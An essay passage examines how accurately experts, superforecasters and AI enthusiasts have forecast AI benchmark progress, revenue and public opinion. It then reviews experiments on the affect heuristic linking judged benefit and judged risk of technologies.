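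Independent experts expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, economists and other specialists. In 2025 it asked members what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average they expected about 23% to choose the rapid scenario, which resembled some of what the company heads were predicting for 2026 or 2027. The panel members had less to gain from predicting early dates, but they also hadn't seen the companies' unreleased models, so the gap could reflect the companies' interests, their better information or both.

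### Whether the people closest to AI are less sure of it

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that people at a middle distance from a technology are the most confident in it. The people who designed and tested guidance systems were less certain of the accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the figures were more confident. People outside the programme, such as supporters of crewed bombers, were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called the low uncertainty of the middle group the certainty trough.

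Heavy users in METR's survey reported larger gains from AI than METR's own staff did, who study such gains professionally. Leading researchers interviewed about automating AI research disagreed on whether self-improving AI was possible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers from METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the internal evidence, much of which was ambiguous.

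Other evidence links closeness to a technology with optimism about it. The top-rated experts in Tichy's surveys were the closest to their fields and the most optimistic, and Anthropic's staff were much more likely than the public to expect Nobel-level discoveries from AI by 2030. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen similarly argued in a 2005 study that some climate modellers had become so attached to their models that they were worse at seeing the flaws than well-informed users.

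The difficulty is partly that MacKenzie was writing about certainty, while most AI studies measure optimism. A researcher could expect AGI in 2030 but admit it might take until 2060, while an enthusiastic user could expect it in 2035 and rule out any date after 2040. The researcher is more optimistic but much less certain.

AI company staff are also hard to place on MacKenzie's curve, because they both build the models and use them heavily at work. An engineer may know how uncertain the next training run is and still overrate how much the current model speeds up the job. A survey testing whether the certainty trough applies to AI would have to ask model builders, heavy users and outsiders for 80% ranges instead of single dates. If it does apply, heavy users should give the narrowest ranges.

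## How AI forecasts scored once the answers were known

Many forecasts about AI have come due, so it is now possible to check whether the people who expected the most from AI expected it too soon. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. People who expected more were often closer, though some of the boldest forecasts were too early. Forecasts of other outcomes, such as AI sales and AI's place in public opinion, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

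### The first scored forecasts

The 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues later repeated, is one of the oldest sets of AI forecasts that anyone has scored. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching each of 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, compared the median dates with what had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared six years later. It judged them "just right" overall, but acknowledged that the scoring was hard and subjective. All the respondents worked in AI, so by this assessment their involvement in the field had not led them to forecast dates that were too early.

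Professional superforecasters greatly underestimated how well AI models would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They made their predictions in a mid-2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got about 50%.

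Steinhardt repeated the contest for 2023, and the forecasters again underestimated progress. AI experts underestimated it by even more. Steinhardt's own forecasts were better. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, so he had expected slightly too much, and the MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly too little. Sarma and colleagues note that across these contests the true scores were in the far right tail of what experts and superforecasters had predicted, which means these forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely.

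Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, runs a tournament that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, so its results can't show whether people who expect more from AI forecast more accurately.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison, because one group expected more from AI than the other. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, along with many shorter-term developments. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

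By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on difficult tests: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Brier scores treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, which is only approximate for MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY because participants forecast a score on those tests.

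| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Domain experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score, and the domain experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median domain expert in 2030, which were 10 and 5 years too late. The domain experts were closer on all four outcomes, but they were still badly wrong about the Olympiad.

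The participants' written arguments help explain why so many of them expected too little. Some based their forecasts on the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others noted that many optimistic predictions had failed in AI's roughly 75-year history. Archives of old AI forecasts support this longer view, but it led people to underestimate progress on these four tests. One team acknowledged that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

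Superforecasters and domain experts both expected too much progress in green technology, and the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

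In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the generalists did. This resembles Tichy's finding that self-rated top experts were the most optimistic about their own topics. Such optimism would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate, because AI progressed quickly, and the climate experts' forecasts less accurate, because climate technologies progressed slowly. The AI experts may also have known something useful that the superforecasters didn't, and the tournament results can't show how much of their accuracy came from that knowledge and how much from optimism that happened to be right.

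Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend.

Most of the tournament's forecasts about more advanced AI cannot be scored yet. Forecasters estimated when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046, but only nine domain experts answered. The median probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists was 46% among five domain experts and about 21% among superforecasters.

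Those five may not have been typical. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts gave a median probability of only 20% for AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world to a comparable extent, which may explain much of the drop. But one or two enthusiastic members can also move the median of a group of five by decades.

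### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 were enthusiasts in that they expected a great deal from AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Many were also afraid of it, since three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

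The questions covered five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and American public opinion. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that an engineer's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. Revenue is the annualized rate at the end of the year. The table shows the results as Epoch AI scored them.

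| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
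| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts were good. Scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath rose almost exactly as much as the median respondent expected. The actual rise was 78% of the forecast rise on SWE-bench Verified, 135% on OSWorld and 174% on Cybench. There is no sign here that the forecasters were carried away by their hopes or fears, since they clearly overestimated progress on one benchmark and underestimated it on two.

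Respondents' stated uncertainty was also about right on benchmarks. They could add a range that they were 80% confident would contain the outcome, and about 81% of the ranges across the five benchmarks did. However, all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same result, so the hundreds of ranges amount to at most five independent tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges counted as correct for that benchmark may be based on the lower number.

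Part of the error on Cybench arose because the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, because doing so might bring more scrutiny.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave later respondents an advantage. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave higher forecasts, which turned out to be somewhat too high. The two groups forecast the same benchmark within seven weeks of each other, so the date someone answered could matter as much as their general view of AI.

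Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake as the later group. In May 2025 the analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% a reasonable forecast. The analyst later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3's sudden jump. An impressive demonstration seems to have made forecasts too high here, as Klein's dot-estimating contest might suggest, but it also corrected forecasts that would otherwise have been much too low.

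### Whether short timelines went with worse forecasts

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. If their early timelines came from a general tendency to expect too much, their benchmark forecasts should have been less accurate.

People with timelines up to 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest. Their mean score on the five benchmarks, where higher is better, was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those with later timelines. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. These gaps of about 0.07 are tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, so if the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

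This is good evidence that having a shorter timeline didn't make forecasters much less accurate over one year. It is much weaker evidence about sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Someone who expected it in 2035 counted as having a late timeline, though that is early compared with most other surveys.

Several people with a reputation for very short timelines did well individually. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They gained the most over other forecasters on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much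 progress.

These rankings cover only staff who agreed to publish their names, and people with poor scores may have been less willing. The AI Futures Project helped to run the survey and has an interest in showing that its staff forecast well. Even so, these results give little reason to think that short timelines made people bad at forecasting the following year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who had shortened her timelines in 2022, came third.

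Larsen and Kokotajlo also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The team later graded its forecasts for 2025 and found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. This is the clearest case of people with high expectations for AI predicting progress too early.

The scenario has AI systems outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, as in 2025, that would take about 35 months, which moves the date to around March 2028. This assumes the pace stays at 65%, but the scenario's most important claim is that AI will speed up AI research, and progress in 2025 doesn't test that claim very well.

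A detailed scenario can also be faster than its authors' own forecasts. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, another of the authors, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, several years after the events of the scenario, though many readers will have remembered the 2027 in the title. The 65% therefore measures how far the published scenario ran ahead of actual events in 2025, not the error in what each author believed.

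### The expert panel since 2025

The organisers of LEAP designed the panel to avoid many of the problems of one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy, and the organisers write down in advance how they will decide each question.

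Murphy and colleagues also compared respondents with the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Adjusting for these and other imbalances hardly changed the results.

Forecasts differed little between kinds of expert. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups' forecasts on every question where a higher number clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance would produce about 5%. People who work in the AI industry were not noticeably more optimistic than economists. This counts against the idea that involvement in AI by itself leads people to forecast much earlier AI advances, although each group was small enough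 for moderate differences to go undetected.

As a group, the experts forecast faster progress than the public on 71% of the forecasts that could be compared and slower progress on 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed they usually expected slower progress. The median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the median member of the public and 8% for the median superforecaster.

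The panel's early forecasts about AI's abilities have so far been too low. At the end of 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median forecast.

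The forecast error was smaller than the percentages make it seem. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that any AI had solved. The forecast was still far too low, but a couple of problems can change the score a lot on a benchmark that small.

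A survey in April and May 2026 asked for forecasts of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts forecast that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

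On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected the figure to rise by 1.9 hours over about eight months, and it rose by 1.6 hours in less than three weeks. It was then only 18 minutes below their median forecast, with more than seven months left. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the final figure for 2026 will very probably be higher than that forecast. METR's May result had already passed the forecast from members of the public, which was the lowest.

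In the same survey, the experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the majority would agree, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

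Those dates are earlier than the overall forecast because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050. With the experts' later dates included, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, more than 25 years after the median HLMI date in the AI Digest survey. HLMI is also harder to achieve because it includes physical work, so the gap in expectations is larger than the dates suggest.

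Superforecasters have been revising their views faster than experts. In mid-2025, both groups first rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where a higher level means a more important technology. Nine months later, the average rating among people who answered both times had risen by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Treating superforecasters as the cautious side in arguments about AI would therefore be out of date.

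### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 the panel's members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

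On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result.

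The proof came little more than a year after the panel's forecast. The median expert's 20% forecast implies about a 5% chance of a proof this early, assuming one was equally likely in every year up to 2030. The chance rises to about 8% if the expert allowed for the institute's two-year wait before accepting a solution. Events this unlikely do sometimes happen, but together with the benchmark results, the early proof suggests that the panel expected too little progress.

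The official answer may take much longer because it depends on the Forecasting Research Institute's own rules, which the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If the AI only assisted, a panel of five experts must also agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

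The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it had previously declared solved. If it took as long to accept the Riemann proof published in 2027, it would do so in 2034, and the answer to the 2030 question would be no. The median expert, who gave 20%, would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.04, but would score 0.64 if the institute accepted the proof by the end of 2030. The mathematics is the same either way, so the score would partly measure how well forecasters had read the rules. The rules are unlikely to matter for the 2040 question, on which a 60% forecast would score 0.16.

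Mayland had given 40% for 2030, about twice the median, and 80% for 2040. A January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Panellists who gave high forecasts often mentioned this too, while many of the others ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

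The Riemann proof appeared about four months after the end of Hassabis's window. It came from a different company and solved a different problem from the one his company was reported to be working on. As a forecast of what AI could do, his statement was much more accurate than that of the institute's president, who had far less to gain from an optimistic answer. The records on cultured meat and driverless cars suggest that it is often sensible to discount a claim because the speaker has a stake in it, but here people who did so ended up further from the truth.

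### Why sales and public opinion are harder to forecast

Forecasters did best on benchmark scores when they had a recent trend to extend and took it seriously, as the AI Digest respondents did. They did worse on questions that weren't about tests. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because respondents had less good data on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Changes in public opinion, for example, have no record as tidy as the history of benchmark scores.

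The errors were not all in the same direction, though. The AI Digest respondents forecast only slightly more than half of the revenue that AI companies reached. If people who are keen on a technology underestimate how hard it is to sell, as Tichy argued about his experts, these respondents should have expected too much revenue.

Some of that miss came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the correct total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion too low. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused the annual rate with the year's total, but few of their written explanations supported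 that.

The same respondents expected AI to become a much bigger political issue than it did. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and some people expected more than 5%, often because they thought AI would disrupt jobs. The real figure was about 0.6%. Respondents who spent their days thinking about AI may have overestimated how much other people thought about it. The respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's own danger ratings had a mixed record.

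Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has argued that models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines expect and more useful at the pace people with long timelines expect. The benchmark results fit the first claim, but the revenue result fits the second badly, since even a group with unusually short timelines underestimated revenue. A rise in revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not how much they gain from it.

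LEAP's question about driverless taxis should be a good test of whether experts overestimate how fast people adopt AI, because companies have to build vehicles and win permission city by city. Mayland forecast that driverless taxis would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. He compared the technology to a battery, because its abilities build up quickly but reach the world more slowly. Other panellists who gave low forecasts pointed to the industry's broken promises, including Musk's. If the experts' taxi forecasts prove too high after their programming and mathematics forecasts proved too low, that would be evidence that they underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast people adopt it.

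### How much the scores can settle

The many scored forecasts test only a few separate things. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave each of the four actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts' picture of AI. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 98% sure that it was the domain experts.

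The outcomes weren't independent, however, because all four depended on large language models improving unusually quickly. Anyone who failed to foresee that would have been wrong on every question. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1, and the same person should be only about 70% to 80% sure. The AI Digest benchmarks also tend to rise together, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to five.

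The questions may favour people who expect progress. Survey writers choose benchmarks that are difficult for current models but likely to see higher scores before the deadline, and AI companies often train their models to do well on the same tests. Some AI Digest respondents gave this as a reason for expecting high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Hardly anyone asks for forecasts about abilities that nobody expects to improve in the next year, and enthusiasts might do worst on those.

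The AI Digest forecasts also covered only about a year, and the tournament's resolved AI forecasts less than three. Early AI researchers went wrong over decades, and nobody can yet score today's enthusiasts over that long a period. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was nearly unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, so it may also be a poor guide to their AGI dates.

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores correctly can still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, because people disagree about what the scores show. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI notes that someone with this view can still expect scores to rise quickly, because they think the scores are a poor guide to progress towards HLMI. Erdil and Lifland could therefore agree on every benchmark in the AI Digest survey and still differ by decades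 on AGI. RE-Bench, for example, has tidy tasks that give fast feedback, while real AI research can involve codebases of millions of lines.

The first large group of AGI forecasts can be checked in 2030. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by then. In the 2022 tournament, the five domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed that AGI exists by then, and superforecasters gave 1%. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2030, the respondents with the shortest timelines will have been too early, but the size of their error won't be known until it arrives.

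## How a technology's judged benefit lowers its judged risk

People who distrust enthusiasts also claim that enthusiasts underestimate a technology's risks. Enthusiasts could make this mistake even if they know as much as everyone else. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both benefit and risk from their overall feeling about a technology, so someone who likes it sees more benefit and less danger. Psychologists proposed this to explain why people often rate the most beneficial technologies as the least risky. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern, since cars, surgery and electricity are very useful but also kill people.

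In experiments, learning about a technology's benefits usually makes people judge it less risky. The effect is modest, and no one has established that people's feelings about the technology cause it.

### How the puzzle arose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used historical data to estimate how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he found that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. If that is right, people tolerate about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as useful, so risk and benefit should rise together.

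In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. Some participants rated only the benefits to society, while others rated only the risk of dying and were told to ignore the benefits. Electric power had the highest average benefit (86) and a moderate risk (33), while handguns had the highest risk (77) and a low benefit (26). Nuclear power was high on both, at 64 for risk and 58 for benefit. Across all 30 items, there was almost no correlation between average risk and average benefit (about 0.06).

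Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had reached the same conclusion in the early 1980s, writing that perceived risks and benefits seemed to have little systematic relationship. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) nevertheless cites the 1978 study as an early sign that people see less risk where they see more benefit. That seems to overstate the 1978 evidence. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, a 1984 study in which 159 people rated 15 health topics, perceived risk rose with perceived benefit for some topics and fell with it for others.

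In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) measured the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways. Both times, people tended to judge activities they saw as risky to be low in benefit. Participants also gave their overall opinion of each activity on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. Those who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

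Two explanations fit that result. People's feelings about a technology could influence both ratings, or people could weigh its benefits against its risks and report the balance whichever one they were asked to rate.

### Technologies compared, and people compared

Psychologists report two different correlations between risk and benefit, and only one of them bears on enthusiasts.

A correlation across technologies compares the ratings of different things. Suppose everyone rates vaccines 2 for risk and 7 for benefit, motorcycles 5 and 3, and cigarettes 7 and 1. The correlation between risk and benefit is almost −1, even though everyone agrees on every rating. The ratings may also all be correct, since cigarettes really are dangerous and have little benefit.

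A correlation across people compares different people's ratings of the same technology. For nuclear power, it is negative if people who see more benefit also tend to see less risk. This is the correlation to use when asking whether enthusiasts judge a technology safer than sceptics do.

The correlation between judged risk and judged benefit across technologies also depends heavily on which items are on the list. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, surveyed 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35 about 64 activities. The correlation was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when separate groups rated each. The researchers take this as support for the affect heuristic. But their list includes many activities that are harmful and useless, such as taking cocaine and shoplifting, and many that are safe and beneficial, such as reading and drinking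 water. The 1978 list includes police work, fire fighting and surgery, which are dangerous and valuable, and its correlation is close to zero. Among the recreational activities in the 2020 survey, the correlation was only −0.35.

### Judging against the clock

Finucane and colleagues tried to separate feeling from calculation by rushing people. A deadline should weaken the link between judged risk and judged benefit if people weigh good against bad, because they would have less time to do it, but strengthen the link if they rely on a quick feeling.

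In one experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 hazards, such as cars and chemical plants, from 1 to 7 for risk and for benefit. For 28 of the students, chosen at random, a clock on the screen ran down in 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

| Correlation between judged risk and benefit | With the clock | Without the clock |
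|---|---|---|
| Across 23 technologies, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across 21 technologies, averaged over each person's own correlation | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, averaged over the 23 technologies | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The middle row leaves out cigarettes and solar power, which had such extreme ratings that they dominated the result.

All three correlations between judged risk and judged benefit were stronger under time pressure, and the correlation across people changed most. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and +0.07 without. For nuclear power, it was −0.30 with time pressure and −0.07 without. It was significant for 13 of the 23 hazards among the students under time pressure, but for only two among the others.

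This result supports the idea that feeling matters when people answer quickly, but it is fragile. Each correlation across people uses data from fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single hazards are very uncertain. The difference in the middle row fell just short of significance, even on a lenient test. The rushed students also spent only about one second less on each risk rating than the others (about 4.4 seconds versus 5.5), so the whole effect would have to come from that difference or from the stress of the deadline.

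The students who weren't rushed may be the more informative group for the question about enthusiasts, because a researcher who has thought about the dangers of AI for years is in a very different position from a student with five seconds to answer. Among the unrushed students, the correlation between judged benefit and judged risk was −0.12, so judged benefit accounted for only about 1% of the variation in judged risk. Finucane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger links partly because participants were hurrying through a long questionnaire.

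### Hearing about one side only

Finucane and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence that judged benefit influences judged risk, because they changed one and measured the effect on the other. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each student received only one kind of information: that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low.

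Students in the high-benefit group, for example, read that nuclear power doesn't depend on imported oil and can meet a growing demand for electricity. They read nothing about accidents or waste. Someone who judges risk and benefit separately should therefore change only the benefit rating, while someone who judges both from one feeling should like nuclear power more and also rate it as less risky.

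Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. Every participant read about all three technologies, in passages that described either the risk or the benefit as high or low. The table gives the affect heuristic's four predictions and the average change in participants' ratings of whichever of the two the passage did not mention.

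| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Change found, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |

In the original experiment, students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Students read about either risk or benefit, and their rating of the other moved in the predicted direction in ten of the twelve combinations of technology and information. In both exceptions, the information described low benefits.

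Individual students were much less consistent than these averages suggest. The information changed the rating it was meant to change in only half the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendic and colleagues report correlations of −0.87 for the American sample and −0.84 for the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original study. These large correlations each come from just twelve points, one for each combination of technology and information. They measure how reliably the two ratings moved in opposite directions when averaged over a group, not how far the ratings moved. The table is a better guide to that, with changes of up to a point on a ten-point scale.

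Contrary to the prediction, reading that a technology had low benefits again did not raise its judged risk, which if anything fell slightly. Participants did believe what they read, since they rated the benefits considerably lower afterwards. Neither experiment had a group that read something neutral and then gave new ratings, so part of the drop in judged risk after good news about benefits could be general drift. The gap between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups, which was 0.48 points, avoids that problem.

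Information about risk had a larger effect than information about benefit. The benefit ratings of people who read that risks were high and people who read that they were low moved apart by 1.75 points, more than three times the gap that information about benefit produced. People also changed their judgments of risk more after reading about risk than they changed their judgments of benefit after reading about benefit.

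This asymmetry matters for the common complaint that enthusiasts underestimate risks. People became a little less worried about a technology after an attractive account of its benefits, but they thought it considerably less useful after an alarming account of its dangers. If the same holds outside the laboratory, fear may distort people's view of a technology's benefits more than enthusiasm distorts their view of its risks.

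### Whether feeling is the cause

In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues say the two Finucane experiments demonstrate that feeling influences judgment directly. Efendic and colleagues, however, point out that neither the original experiment nor their own showed that the passages changed judgments by changing people's feelings. The experiments establish that information about risk can change judged benefit, and that favourable information about benefit can change judged risk, but several other mechanisms could produce these effects.

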